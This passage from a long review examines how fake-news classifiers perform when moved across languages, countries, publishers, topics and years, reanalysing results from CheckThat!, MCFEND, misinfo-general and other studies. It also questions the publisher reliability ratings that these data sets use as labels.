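| English → Arabic | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Arabic → English | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| English → Chinese | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
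| English → Polish | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Arabic → Polish | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Polish → Arabic | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Transfer between English and Turkish worked well and is the most encouraging result in the table. Both sets of posts come from the same collection, MiDe-22, and cover the same topics, including COVID-19, refugees and the war in Ukraine. The posts in the other three languages come from separate collections that cover only COVID-19. Ozcelik and colleagues conclude that similar content matters more than similar languages, and the English–Turkish result supports this. With topics and labelling roughly constant, training on the other language lowered F1 by about nine points.

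They also highlight the transfer from Arabic to Polish, where the three models had recovery ratios of 95%, 92% and 93%. But 95 of the 116 Polish test posts are true, and a program that called every post true would get almost exactly those ratios. Since all three models match, they likely called every post true too. This is strange, because the published counts list 83% of the Arabic training posts as false. Perhaps the Arabic labels were reversed. In any case, this result is not evidence that anything about misinformation carried over between the two languages.

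### From English to German

The 2022 CheckThat! competition tested transfer on news articles. *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab* (Köhler, Shahi and colleagues, 2022) describes 900 English articles for training, 364 for development, and test sets of 612 English and 586 German articles. Competitors had to classify each article's main claim as true, false, partially false or "other", a class for claims without enough evidence. The organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

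The best score was 0.339 on English and 0.290 on German. (The overview's abstract gives 0.242 for German, but that is the score of the organisers' baseline.) Different teams won the two contests, so it's more useful to compare entries from the same team:

| Team | Approach to German | English macro F1 | German macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ur-iw-hnt | Translated the test articles into English | 0.283 | 0.290 |
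| Organisers' baseline | Translated the test articles into English | 0.312 | 0.242 |
| NITK-IT_NLP | Multilingual transformer (mDeBERTa) | 0.298 | 0.225 |
| AIT_FHSTP | Translated the training articles into German | 0.155 | 0.195 |
| Awakened | Multilingual sentence representations (XLM) | 0.323 | 0.186 |

Two of the teams did slightly better on German than on English, but their English scores were poor. The winner on English was 54.7% accurate, while calling every article false would have been right 51.5% of the time. These systems had learned so little in English that their results are weak evidence about transfer.

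The mix of labels also changed. About half of the English test articles were false, but only a third of the German ones. In the training data, 52% of the labels were "false", and a system that leans towards that label will lose accuracy on the German set even if it processes German perfectly. In an extreme case, the published scores of the team NoFake show that its system labelled every German article false, for an accuracy of 32.6%. Labelling every English article false would have scored almost 19 points more.

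The results don't settle whether translation is better than a multilingual model. The German winner translated the articles with Google Translate, shortened them, and classified them with a large version of BERT. *Multilingual fake news detection* compared the two approaches on news in nine languages, including Hindi and Swahili, and found that multilingual models did better. Both findings could be right, since machine translation is better for German than for Swahili.

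Chu, Xie and Wang (2021), in *Cross-language fake news detection*, studied fake news in English and Chinese and found that its textual features were more complex in Chinese. They called detection across languages "potentially feasible". The results in *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning for Fake News Detector in a Low-Resource Language* (2022) are less hopeful. The paper reports that adding information about the people and organisations in an article, which needs no translation, raised accuracy. But the seven variants in its comparison of the detector's components scored only between 51.6% and 56.1%.

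Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025), in *PolyTruth*, fine-tuned five multilingual transformers on short statements in more than 25 languages. The best, RemBERT, was 87.1% accurate, but every language appeared in both training and testing, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new one. The false statements came from European fact-checkers, while the researchers used an OpenAI model to generate most of the true ones as corrections of the false ones. Five of the six example corrections in the paper contain a denial such as "never" or "no such ban exists". A classifier could therefore score well by recognising denials, or machine-written prose, in any language.

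### African, South Asian and Arabic news

English and Chinese data dominate this research. For *Detecção de Fake News em Domínios Cruzados*, Braz and Digiampietri ran a search that ended in January 2024 and reviewed 30 studies of classifiers that have to work across topics, publishers or languages. Only two addressed language diversity.

The clearest test on African news involves no change of language. In *Is it Fake?*, De Wet and Marivate (2021) collected 807 articles from South African websites that the news outlets MyBroadband and News24 had listed as suspected sources of disinformation. They added 1,614 real South African articles from Media Monitoring Africa. They then trained classifiers on this collection and tested them on an American one, with 3,164 fake and 3,171 real articles, and did the same in reverse. They used a logistic regression on TF-IDF counts and an LSTM, a neural network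 that reads the words in order. For the LSTM, they also made extra training articles by altering existing ones.

| Classifier | Trained on | F1, same country | F1, other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | US | 0.916 | 0.473 |
| Logistic regression | South Africa | 0.824 | 0.564 |
| LSTM | US | 0.968 | 0.560 |
| LSTM | South Africa | 0.833 | 0.610 |

The logistic regression trained on American news lost 44 points when tested on news from another country that publishes in English. The drop from English to Turkish posts was much smaller, so a shared language is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

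The logistic regression missed most of the fake articles in both directions of transfer. The values the paper calls "per class accuracy" are probably F1 scores for each class, because in the transfer tests the two values average to the overall F1. If so, the South African classifier identified only about 30% of the American fakes, though it correctly labelled about 91% of the real articles. The American classifier identified fewer than a quarter of the South African fakes.

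De Wet and Marivate examined which words influenced their classifiers' decisions. They found exaggerated phrases in South African fake news, such as "unbearable pain" and "wanton violence", as well as repeated sentences. The classifiers also seemed to treat plain words such as "lucky" and "fix issues" as signs of fake news, which might explain why they misclassified some real articles. Exaggeration could well be a sign of fake news in other countries too. But the researchers had copied most of the fake articles by hand from broken, advertisement-filled pages, while the real ones were already cleaned when they got them. The classifiers may therefore have relied partly on leftover page text to separate fake from real articles in the South African data, which would not help them classify American articles.

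They also trained an LSTM on a second American collection, a Kaggle data set that appears to be a copy of ISOT. Its F1 was 0.961 on American articles and 0.657 on South African ones. The scores for each class suggest that it labelled nearly all the fake South African articles and most of the real ones as fake. A classifier that had mainly learned to recognise Reuters articles would do this, because no South African article looks like a Reuters report on Washington.

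Training on articles from both countries raised F1 to 0.906 on a test set that also covered both, higher than either transfer result. This helps anyone who can label South African articles, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would work in Kenya or Nigeria.

For South Asia, the Indian test by Mandava and colleagues is still the closest to a comparison of countries, and it used news in English. *FactNet* (2026) covers Hindi, using a system that retrieves evidence for a single claim and judges the claim against it. The researchers trained it on ten languages, mostly European but including Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and tested it on others. Macro F1 was 0.458 for Hindi and 0.437 for Arabic. Training the same kind of system on machine-translated claims gave 0.389 and 0.351, which again favours the multilingual approach. Dutch, a close relative of two of the training languages, reached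 only 0.483, so the difficulty probably comes mostly from the task rather than the distance between languages. The comparison includes no system trained on Hindi or Arabic claims, so it is unknown how much performance drops in transfer.

Classifiers trained on Arabic news do very well on similar Arabic news. Nassif, Elnagar and colleagues (2022) report accuracy above 98% with transformers in *Arabic Fake News Detection Based on Deep Contextualized Embedding Models*. They trained and tested classifiers on articles collected in Arabic and, separately, on an English collection they had translated into Arabic. The original Arabic articles gave better results. Because they tested each classifier on the same collection it was trained on, the study does not show how a classifier trained on translated American news would do on Arabic news.

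Nassif and colleagues also describe an earlier study that reached 98.6% accuracy in separating articles on satirical websites from those of the Arabic services of the BBC and CNN. Because the reliable articles came from only two publishers, a classifier could get that score by recognising their house styles. A better test would train a classifier on reliable and unreliable publishers in Egypt and test it on both kinds in Morocco. Written Arabic is largely the same in both countries, so the test would need no translation.

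## Labels that mean different things in different places

To test a classifier trained on Egyptian news in Morocco, someone would have to decide which publishers in each country are unreliable. Having two bodies with different rules decide this would cause concept shift, while a smaller share of unreliable articles in Morocco would cause label shift. Both problems are common because ratings cover some countries much better than others and researchers simplify the ratings in different ways.

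### Which countries' publishers have ratings

NewsGuard, a company that scores news websites from 0 to 100 on nine journalistic criteria, rated only American sites at first. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined how well its database covers different countries and found that coverage and scores had been fairly stable since 2022, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. The group's conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), list the database's size as about 12,000 news domains.

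NewsGuard scored American publishers consistently lower than publishers elsewhere. If researchers base their labels on these scores, a larger share of American publishers will probably count as unreliable, and a classifier can then use American subjects as a sign of unreliability. Horne and colleagues' UK-trained classifiers may have done this.

Reliability ratings are sparser outside North America and Western Europe. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter/X, found several genuine news outlets from Kenya, Nigeria and India among the most shared unrated domains. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the company now covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Both can be true because a few large publishers attract most of the engagement, so a worldwide percentage can hide a country with hardly any ratings.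 *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025), an audit of search results on one subject, found that most of the websites had no NewsGuard rating and that the unrated ones were generally less prominent. A classifier would be most useful for small websites like these.

### How a publisher's country affects its rating

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates 9,365 sources. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) criticize its method in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*. MBFC's credibility rating adds up points for factual reporting, political balance, traffic and age. It then subtracts one point if the publisher's country has "limited freedom" and two if it has "total oppression".

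Suppose a new newspaper has a mixed factual record (1 point), a clear political leaning (1) and medium traffic (1), for a total of three points and medium credibility. If it published the same articles from a country with limited freedom, it would lose a point and have low credibility. This penalty may be sensible on average, since censored newspapers leave a lot out, but a classifier that reads only the text cannot learn it. Horne and colleagues and Verhoeven and colleagues used other MBFC ratings, which do not include the penalty.

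The factual rating can depend on the country, because failed fact-checks make up 40% of it and a publisher in a country with few fact-checkers has fewer chances to fail one. The rating for political leaning has a fixed reference point. Its economic part runs from −10 for communism to +10 for unregulated markets, and a newspaper that favours strongly regulated capitalism gets −5. Many European newspapers that count as centrist at home might get a similar score.

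Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues point out that one man, Dave Van Zandt, owns MBFC and makes all its final decisions, and that MBFC describes its method as "not a tested scientific method". MBFC also introduced a much more detailed scoring system in 2025, so older and newer data sets may follow different rules. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues want researchers to stop using MBFC altogether, but that seems too strong if its ratings agree with those of other experts.

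### How far raters agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of MBFC and NewsGuard. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues concluded that experts generally agree on which publishers are better than others. But they did not break the results down by country, so raters may agree less about Nigerian publishers than about American ones. Only 1,691 of the domains rated by MBFC or NewsGuard, about 17%, were rated by both.

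Raters who rank publishers in the same order can still disagree about which ones are unreliable. Lin and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 to each set. Scores fell below it for 80% of the websites rated by one group of professional fact-checkers and 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Much of this gap probably arose because the fact-checkers had mostly rated dubious websites. But raters also put some publishers on different sides of the cut-off. The *Chicago Tribune* got 0.58 from the fact-checkers and between 0.83 and 0.92 from four other raters. Fox News got 0.61 from Ad Fontes Media and between 0.48 and 0.58 from four others.

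Lühring and colleagues warn against two-way labels for a related reason. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, co-author Jana Lasser explains that changes in NewsGuard's database can greatly alter how much untrustworthy news a study finds, and she recommends using the full score where possible. Most classifiers in this literature predict two classes, so their developers have to choose a cut-off.

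Fact-checkers who judge individual claims seem to agree well. Fetzer (2023), in *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*, reports that a comparison of four services, including Snopes and PolitiFact, found their verdicts generally consistent. But services that agree on every claim they both check can still produce very different training data if they choose different claims, as Reuters and the German agency dpa do.

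### Satire and half-truths

Fact-checkers often use more than two verdicts, so researchers who need two classes have to decide where to put the middle ones. In *MCFEND*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) combined the verdicts of 14 fact-checkers and other labellers into one Chinese collection. They made different choices from Dell'Oglio and colleagues and Janicka and colleagues, who both used PolitiFact's six-way ratings of short political statements, collected in LIAR and its extended version, LIAR-PLUS.

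| Researchers | Material | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oglio and colleagues | "Half-true" statements | Real |
| Dell'Oglio and colleagues | "Barely-true" statements | Fake |
| Janicka and colleagues | "Mostly-true", "half-true" and "barely-true" statements | Left out |
| Li and colleagues | "Partial truth" and "partial error" | Fake |
| Dell'Oglio and colleagues | Satire, in two of their ten data sets | Real |
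| Verhoeven and colleagues | Satirical publishers | Unreliable |

A single choice about which labels count as fake can cause both concept shift and label shift. About a fifth of the LIAR statements are "half-true". Moving them from real to fake would reverse the labels of some 2,600 statements without changing their text (concept shift) and raise the share of fake statements from 44% to 65% (label shift).

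Li and colleagues also counted items marked "outdated video" or "past news" as fake. An old report may have been accurate when first published and become misleading only when someone shared it again as new. Its text would then match that of a true report, so no text classifier could tell them apart.

### Precision when unreliable articles are rare

Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of unreliable articles and wrongly flags 20% of reliable ones. Its precision is

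precision = 0.8s ÷ (0.8s + 0.2(1 − s))

where s is the share of unreliable articles. The table shows what happens for every 1,000 articles:

| Share unreliable | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 752 | 12 | 98% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 14% | 112 | 172 | 39% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 2.3% | 18 | 195 | 9% |

The classifier is 80% accurate in every row, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. When 5% of articles are unreliable, the classifier would reach 80% precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of the reliable ones.

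Several of these shares come from real data. Nine of the fact-checkers in MCFEND labelled 94% of their combined items fake, because people mostly ask fact-checkers about things that look false. Many training sets are about 50% fake, often because researchers balanced them. Richard Fletcher of the University of Oxford and his co-authors studied news outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany between 2017 and 2021. Outlets that NewsGuard rated untrustworthy received 14.0% of Facebook engagement with news and 2.3% of web traffic. These are shares of attention rather than of articles, but they suggest that a classifier with 80% precision in a balanced test would be wrong about most of what it flagged in everyday use.

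### Chinese classifiers and other fact-checkers

MCFEND shows both kinds of shift. Its 23,789 items fall into three groups. One comes from nine Chinese-language fact-checkers in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere. Another comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network with its own fact-checking centre. For the remaining group, Li and colleagues took labelled English articles, translated the headlines into Chinese and searched Google News for them. They kept the most similar of the top five results and gave it the English article's label. Some of those labels had come from a list of unreliable websites, so a Chinese article could be labelled based on an American website's reputation. A Chinese report that debunked an American hoax might also have been labelled fake.

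The strongest classifier on Weibo was BERT-EMO, which combines the article's text with the emotions expressed in it and in readers' comments. The table gives its macro F1:

| Test items | Fake | Everything called fake | BERT-EMO trained on Weibo | BERT-EMO trained on all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 49% | 0.330 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| Chinese-language fact-checkers | 94% | 0.485 | 0.405 | 0.514 |
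| Matches for English articles | 86% | 0.461 | 0.287 | 0.545 |

(The paper's text gives 0.572 and 0.343 for the Weibo-trained classifier on the last two groups, but these are its accuracies.)

The Weibo-trained classifier did worse on both other groups than a program that called everything fake. Judging by its scores, it flagged roughly 60% of both the fake and the real items from the fact-checkers, a failure that the high share of fake items can't explain. The better-known figure in the paper's abstract, a fall from 0.943 to 0.470, is weaker evidence of failure. Li and colleagues describe the 817 test items behind it as fake news. If none of them was real, even a perfect classifier would have had a macro F1 of only about 0.5.

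Li and colleagues concluded that training on several sources makes classifiers more robust. After such training, all six classifiers they tested were 89% to 94% accurate on the fact-checkers' items. But labeling every one of those items fake would have been 94% accurate, so the classifiers may mainly have learned that items of this kind are usually fake.

In the same paper, classifiers that use readers' comments lost less accuracy in the move from Weibo to all sources. This difference probably comes from the test items. For the other four classifiers, overall accuracy matches the size-weighted average of the three groups. For BERT-EMO that average would be about 65%, but the reported accuracy is 82%. Weibo items must have made up more of its test set, perhaps because many of the other items had no comments.

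Li and colleagues do not report separate scores for mainland, Taiwanese and Hong Kong fact-checkers. Those scores would have come closer to a comparison between regions.

### Tests across whole data sets

Janicka and colleagues (2019) were among the first to test classifiers on data sets they weren't trained on, and reported a performance loss of about 20%. In a follow-up, *Towards universal methods for fake news detection*, Pszona, Janicka and colleagues (2022) pointed out that such data sets are labelled in three ways. In the 2019 experiment, the labels in a Kaggle collection came from a list of unreliable websites, while those in LIAR and a small BuzzFeed collection relied on fact-checkers and journalists. The fourth collection contained fake stories that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues had paid people to write.

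Averaged over all the published scores, accuracy was 75% within a data set and 53% across data sets. The Kaggle-trained classifiers did worst on BuzzFeed, scoring 31% to 40%. Half of the BuzzFeed articles were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%, and some of the cues the classifiers had learned must have been misleading there. Only two classifiers, both trained on LIAR, did better on another data set than on their own. One scored 53.3% on LIAR and 55.5% on BuzzFeed, and the other scored 64% on LIAR and 79% on Kaggle. The 79% was probably luck, because the other three algorithms scored only 46% to 49% on Kaggle after the same training.

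A classifier can perform worse on a new dataset even when the labelling rule stays the same. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on the 2019 edition of the NELA collection and tested it on the 2020 edition, which also labels articles by publisher. Macro F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.613. They attribute the drop to the different collection periods, but the share of unreliable articles also rose from 22% to 52%. If BERT's error rates in each class had stayed the same, that rise could have lowered macro F1 by at most about eight points. The rest of the 17-point drop must have other causes, such as new events and new publishers, since the 2020 edition has 519 publishers, up from 261.

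The broadest recent comparison is by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, who tested 12 approaches on ten English data sets and treated each data set as a domain. They first trained and tested on the same data set. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer, did best overall:

| Data set | Content | DeBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | News articles, mostly political | 1.00 |
| Infodemic | Social media posts on COVID-19 | 0.97 |
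| Cidii | Articles and posts on Islamic issues | 0.97 |
| Horne | Political articles, including satire | 0.95 |
| NDF | Articles and posts on the Notre-Dame fire | 0.87 |
| Politifact | Political articles | 0.86 |
| Celebrity | Celebrity news | 0.82 |
| FakeVsSatire | Fake political news and satire | 0.78 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Short political statements | 0.63 |
| Fakes | Articles on the war in Syria | 0.47 |

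They then trained each classifier on one data set and tested it on each of the other nine, which gave 90 scores per classifier. DeBERTa's median F1 fell from 0.865 to 0.535. Word-count classifiers and neural networks trained from scratch had medians between 0.50 and 0.52, little better than guessing. Logistic regression had started at 0.765, and BERT fell from 0.805 to 0.51. (A mixture-of-experts model built for such transfer and prompted language models did better on unfamiliar data sets.)

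These falls can't be attributed to a change of country, because none of the comparisons changes only the country. Topic, genre, publisher, period and labelling rule all change from one data set to the next, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues say their design cannot separate these causes. For example, a classifier trained on ISOT and tested on Infodemic goes from news articles from 2016 and 2017 to social media posts about COVID-19.

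In a further experiment, they trained on nine data sets and tested on the tenth. LIAR-PLUS was the hardest for nearly all the classifiers, and DeBERTa's F1 on it was 0.45. (The preprint's table for this experiment lists identical scores for logistic regression and BERT on all ten data sets, and again for two other classifiers. This looks like a copying error, so those rows are best ignored.)

Dell'Oglio and colleagues suggest that LIAR-PLUS is hard partly because PolitiFact's six ratings don't divide neatly into real and fake. That may explain some of the drop from 0.63 to 0.45, but a mismatch with other data sets can't explain why DeBERTa reached only 0.63 when trained on LIAR-PLUS itself. Removing the middle ratings did not seem to help either. Janicka and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, and their classifiers were 53% to 65% accurate within LIAR, where labeling every statement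 fake would have been about 63% accurate. A more likely reason is that the statements are short, averaging about 105 characters, which gives a classifier little information beyond the subject.

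## Separating the effects of publisher, topic, time and political leaning

When a classifier is trained on one data set and tested on another, as in the tests by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, its score can fall for several reasons at once. In 2024, Verhoeven and colleagues released misinfo-general, a benchmark for examining such reasons separately, and the journal version of their paper appeared in July 2026. All the benchmark's articles are in English, come from one series of collections and get their labels from one rating body, so the researchers could change the topic, publisher, year or political leaning while keeping much else the same. Several of the tests vary factors that differ between countries, though none varies the country itself.

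### The articles and the classifier

The articles come from the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022. According to the *Dataset Card for misinfo-general*, Verhoeven and colleagues reduced 7.24 million articles to 4.16 million, from 488 publishers, by removing poor-quality texts and duplicates. Duplicates could otherwise end up in both the training and test sets.

The researchers also replaced web addresses, Twitter handles and each publisher's references to itself with placeholders. The masking may be incomplete. One example headline on the card, "Happy New Year from everyone at the Daily Record and Sunday Mail", still contains the Scottish newspapers' names, although the researchers may have masked the version they gave the classifier.

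In *NELA-GT-2022*, Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022) describe using another placeholder, for copyright reasons, to replace 7 of every 100 tokens in longer articles and 5 of every 20 in articles with fewer than 200 tokens. A short article therefore loses a quarter of its text, which probably makes it harder to classify.

The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check's September 2024 ratings. Each publisher has the same label in all six years, even if its standards rose or fell in that time. Using the same labelling rule for training and testing makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means the benchmark can't be used to study what happens when raters in different countries disagree.

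Verhoeven and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3 as their classifier and trained only a small part of it on labelled news, keeping the other parameters frozen. This reduced the computation needed for each of their many training runs. A mostly frozen network also has less capacity to memorise its training articles, so full fine-tuning might produce higher scores on familiar publishers and larger drops on new ones.

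### What each split changes

The baseline is an article split, with 70% of articles for training, 10% for validation (checking the classifier during training) and 20% for testing. The other splits aim for the same proportions but choose the test articles by some property. The researchers used each year's collection separately instead of pooling all six. The table shows how far the MCC changed from the baseline:

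| Split | Test articles | Change in MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Articles with keywords related to COVID-19 | +0.03 |
| Topic | Articles in the smallest topic clusters | −0.08 |
| Publisher | Articles from the publishers with the fewest articles | −0.10 |
| Time | Articles from other years by publishers seen in training | −0.13 |
| Political leaning | Articles from left-leaning publishers | −0.19 |
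| Political leaning | Articles from right-leaning publishers | −0.37 |

If the two classes are the same size and the classifier is equally accurate on both, MCC equals twice the accuracy minus 1. A loss of 0.10 in MCC then corresponds to a loss of 5 percentage points in accuracy, and a loss of 0.37 to 18.5 points. The classes in these test sets may differ in size, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

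Another split holds out one kind of unreliable publisher. The classifier is trained on publishers that Media Bias/Fact Check labels "Questionable Source" and tested on those it labels "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience", or the reverse, with reliable publishers in both sets. A similar problem would arise in a country where, for example, health hoaxes are more common than partisan websites.

Losses are modest or absent in the first three rows of the table. The claim in Verhoeven and colleagues' journal abstract that misinformation detectors currently cannot generalise to new kinds of data therefore seems too strong for those rows, though it fits the last two better.

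### Topics and COVID-19

The COVID-19 result supports the FakeDeS competition organisers' conclusion about Spanish news. It is better evidence because the training and test articles come from the same collection, and the training articles differ only in lacking the pandemic keywords.

The small gain of 0.03 in MCC is harder to explain. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2021) report in *NELA-GT-2020* that they added 258 outlets in 2020, most of them conspiracy and pseudoscience websites, as well as health news, to a collection that had concentrated on politics. A website that promoted miracle cures before the pandemic probably wrote about vaccines in much the same way, so its COVID-19 articles may have been easy to recognise. The gain could also have come from a different share of unreliable articles among the pandemic stories, without any improvement in the classifier.

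The topic split lowered MCC by 0.08, but it holds out only the smallest topics. The largest ones, which presumably include national politics in this mostly American collection, always stay in the training set. When a classifier is used in another country, that country's national politics is likely to be one of the largest topics in the news but nearly absent from the training data. Small topics may also come mainly from specialised publishers that cover little else, so some of the 0.08 loss could be due to unfamiliar publishers.

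### Other years

For the time split, the researchers trained on one year and tested on the same publishers' articles from every other year. Six years give 30 pairs of training and test years, an average of 2.3 years apart. In half of the pairs, the test articles are older than the training articles, which would never happen in practice.

Some of the loss of 0.13 probably comes from changes in how the articles were collected. A publisher's 2019 articles are mostly political, while its 2020 articles may also include health stories and general news, because Gruppi and colleagues widened the feeds. A classifier trained on the 2019 articles may therefore be tested on new topics as well as a new year. The split avoids a larger problem by testing only on publishers seen in training. Otherwise, the conspiracy websites added in 2020 would appear in the test set for 2019 classifiers, and the result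 would combine the effects of time and new publishers.

Verhoeven and colleagues report less year-to-year variation within publishers than they had expected, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' test on articles from a later year. But the loss of 0.13 is larger than the loss for unseen publishers.

### New publishers and small publishers

The publisher split lowered MCC by 0.10, much less than in earlier tests on new publishers. By the rough conversion above, MCC fell by about 0.33 for RoBERTa in Zhou and colleagues' test and by about 0.40 for BERT in Przybyła's.

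Even the 0.10 drop may overstate the effect of a publisher being new to the classifier, because the researchers held out the publishers with the fewest articles until they had about a fifth of all articles. These must be at least a fifth of the publishers, and probably far more, since a few large outlets usually supply most of a news collection. The baseline score, by contrast, depends mainly on the large outlets.

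Small publishers are harder to classify even when they appear in training. For classifiers from the article split, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the odds of a correct label (the chance of a correct label divided by the chance of a wrong one) rose 1.91-fold for every tenfold increase in a publisher's number of articles. They give 3.82 for a hundredfold increase, which is twice 1.91, but odds ratios multiply, so the correct figure is 1.91 × 1.91, or about 3.65.

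If the classifier is right about 90% of the articles from a publisher with 10,000 articles, its odds of being right are 9 to 1. For an otherwise similar publisher with 100 articles, the odds are 9 ÷ 3.65, or about 2.5 to 1, so it is right about 71% of the time. (The uncorrected figure would give 70%, so the error hardly matters here.) The classifier has seen both publishers in training. Comparing its performance on the same small publishers with and without them in the training data would isolate the effect of a publisher being new, which might well be smaller than 0.10.

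A new website in another region usually has both disadvantages, being small as well as unfamiliar.

### How variety in training affects the loss

The classifier probably lost little on new publishers mainly because its training set contained so many others. Verhoeven and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of publishers in training. When they kept only the most prolific publisher in each class, the gap in MCC between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5. MCC cannot exceed 1, so the classifier scored at most about 0.5 on new publishers.

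The restricted training set also had only 28% as many articles as the original, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The benchmark averages almost 700,000 articles per year. With 70% used for training, 28% of those is still about 136,000. Horne and colleagues had 15,000 articles in their whole American–British experiment. The cleanest comparison would be with a training set of the same size as the restricted one, drawn from all the publishers.

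The gap could also have widened because a classifier trained on only a few publishers can learn their habits more easily, which would raise its score on them and lower its score on others. In either case, a high score on familiar publishers would overstate how well the classifier works elsewhere.

This result fits well with Przybyła's earlier experiments. His collection had only 18 reliable publishers, and his BERT classifier lost about as much as the one trained on the restricted set here. The result is harder to reconcile with the random forests trained on NELA features, which did no better with 52 publishers than with ten. Perhaps those features were too crude to benefit from more variety, or 52 publishers were still too few.

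Training a classifier on a wider range of publishers from one country may not help it in another. Adding a hundred American publishers to a training set adds more ways of writing about America, but no British or Indian news. Verhoeven and colleagues' experiment supports including many publishers from the training region, at least for use on new publishers there, but it does not show how many foreign publishers a classifier needs before it works abroad.

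### Left-leaning and right-leaning publishers

The largest losses came from holding out one side of politics, for example by training on left-leaning and centrist publishers and testing on right-leaning ones. Every publisher on the held-out side is new to the classifier, so these results include some of the loss from unseen publishers. That loss was only 0.10 for small publishers, so politics probably accounts for much of the remaining 0.27 on the right and some of the 0.09 on the left.

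A likely explanation is that the classifier uses political language as a shortcut, for example by treating angry criticism of one party as a sign of unreliable news. On the political side left out of training, unreliable websites attack the other party instead, and reliable newspapers may use some of the phrases the classifier associates with unreliable news.

The loss on right-leaning publishers is about twice as large. If more of the unreliable publishers lean right than left, removing right-leaning publishers from the training data leaves the classifier with few examples of unreliable news. The test set would also contain a higher share of unreliable articles, which can lower MCC by itself. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of the articles in each class has an MCC of 0.80 when the classes are equal in size, but only about 0.62 when nine articles in ten are unreliable. Verhoeven and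 colleagues stratified the split by Media Bias/Fact Check's categories, which may limit this effect.

These two results may be more relevant to transfer between countries than the publisher split. A new outlet in Ohio writes about political arguments that the training data already covers. Partisan outlets in India or Scotland write about Hindu nationalism or Scottish independence, and American training data contains almost none of that language with either label. The American categories of left and right may not fit those outlets either.

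### Does the classifier recognise publishers?

Zhou and colleagues showed, in a test with shuffled ratings, that RoBERTa can recognise publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues tested how easily a classifier can identify an article's publisher in their benchmark, and it reached a multiclass MCC of only 0.18.

An MCC of 0.18 corresponds very roughly to identifying the publisher of one article in five. A classifier that did this and labelled the remaining articles at random would get about 60% of arbitrary two-way labels right. To reach RoBERTa's 95% with shuffled ratings, it would have to identify the publisher of about 90% of the articles. The masked names, the removal of duplicates and the limits of a mostly frozen network may each explain some of this difference.

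The low score also suggests that recognising individual publishers can't explain most of the classifier's performance on reliability. An accuracy of 60% on balanced labels corresponds to an MCC of about 0.2, but the baseline must be at least 0.37 unless the classifier did worse than chance on right-leaning publishers.

In a second check, the researchers left some publishers out of training, which should hurt a classifier that relies on recognising them. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the data offers only limited shortcuts. That is plausible for shortcuts based on a single publisher's name or house style. But a classifier that cannot tell two conspiracy websites apart can still learn that both belong to the same political camp, and the performance losses on held-out political leanings suggest that something like this happened.

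### Why foreign publishers were easier to classify

In the analysis of which publishers the classifiers got right, the odds of a correct label were 2.91 times as high for foreign publishers as for American ones, which seems to contradict the performance losses that other researchers found between countries. A classifier that correctly labels about 80% of an American publisher's articles would correctly label about 92% of a similar foreign publisher's.

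These scores come from the article split, so the foreign publishers were in the training set too. The example record on the dataset card is a *Manchester Evening News* story from January 2020 about a man who threw a beer barrel through a bank window in Wigan. If that story is in the test set, about 70% of the newspaper's other stories from 2020 are in the training set, all with the same label. The classifier can learn from them to associate Wigan with that label, regardless of what this story reports. Horne and colleagues' US-trained classifiers had no British news in their training data, so the two findings are compatible.

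Familiarity explains why the classifiers could do well on foreign publishers, but not why they did better on them than on American publishers, which were just as familiar. Foreign place names and spelling may be useful cues. If most of the foreign publishers in the collection are reliable, a classifier can label anything that looks British as reliable and usually be right, but it would mislabel a British conspiracy website.

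The foreign publishers may also be an unusual selection. Gruppi and colleagues note that they don't know some outlets' country of origin. Anonymous websites may be less likely than established newspapers to publish an address, so the outlets identified as foreign could be mostly well-known ones. The analysis codes each publisher only as American or foreign, so a newspaper in Manchester and a state broadcaster in Moscow would fall into the same category, although a classifier might handle them very differently.

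The benchmark has no split that holds out a country, and Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to evaluate transfer between cultures. They say Media Bias/Fact Check's judgements come from a "narrow, US-centric point of view" and doubt that people from other backgrounds would assign the same labels.

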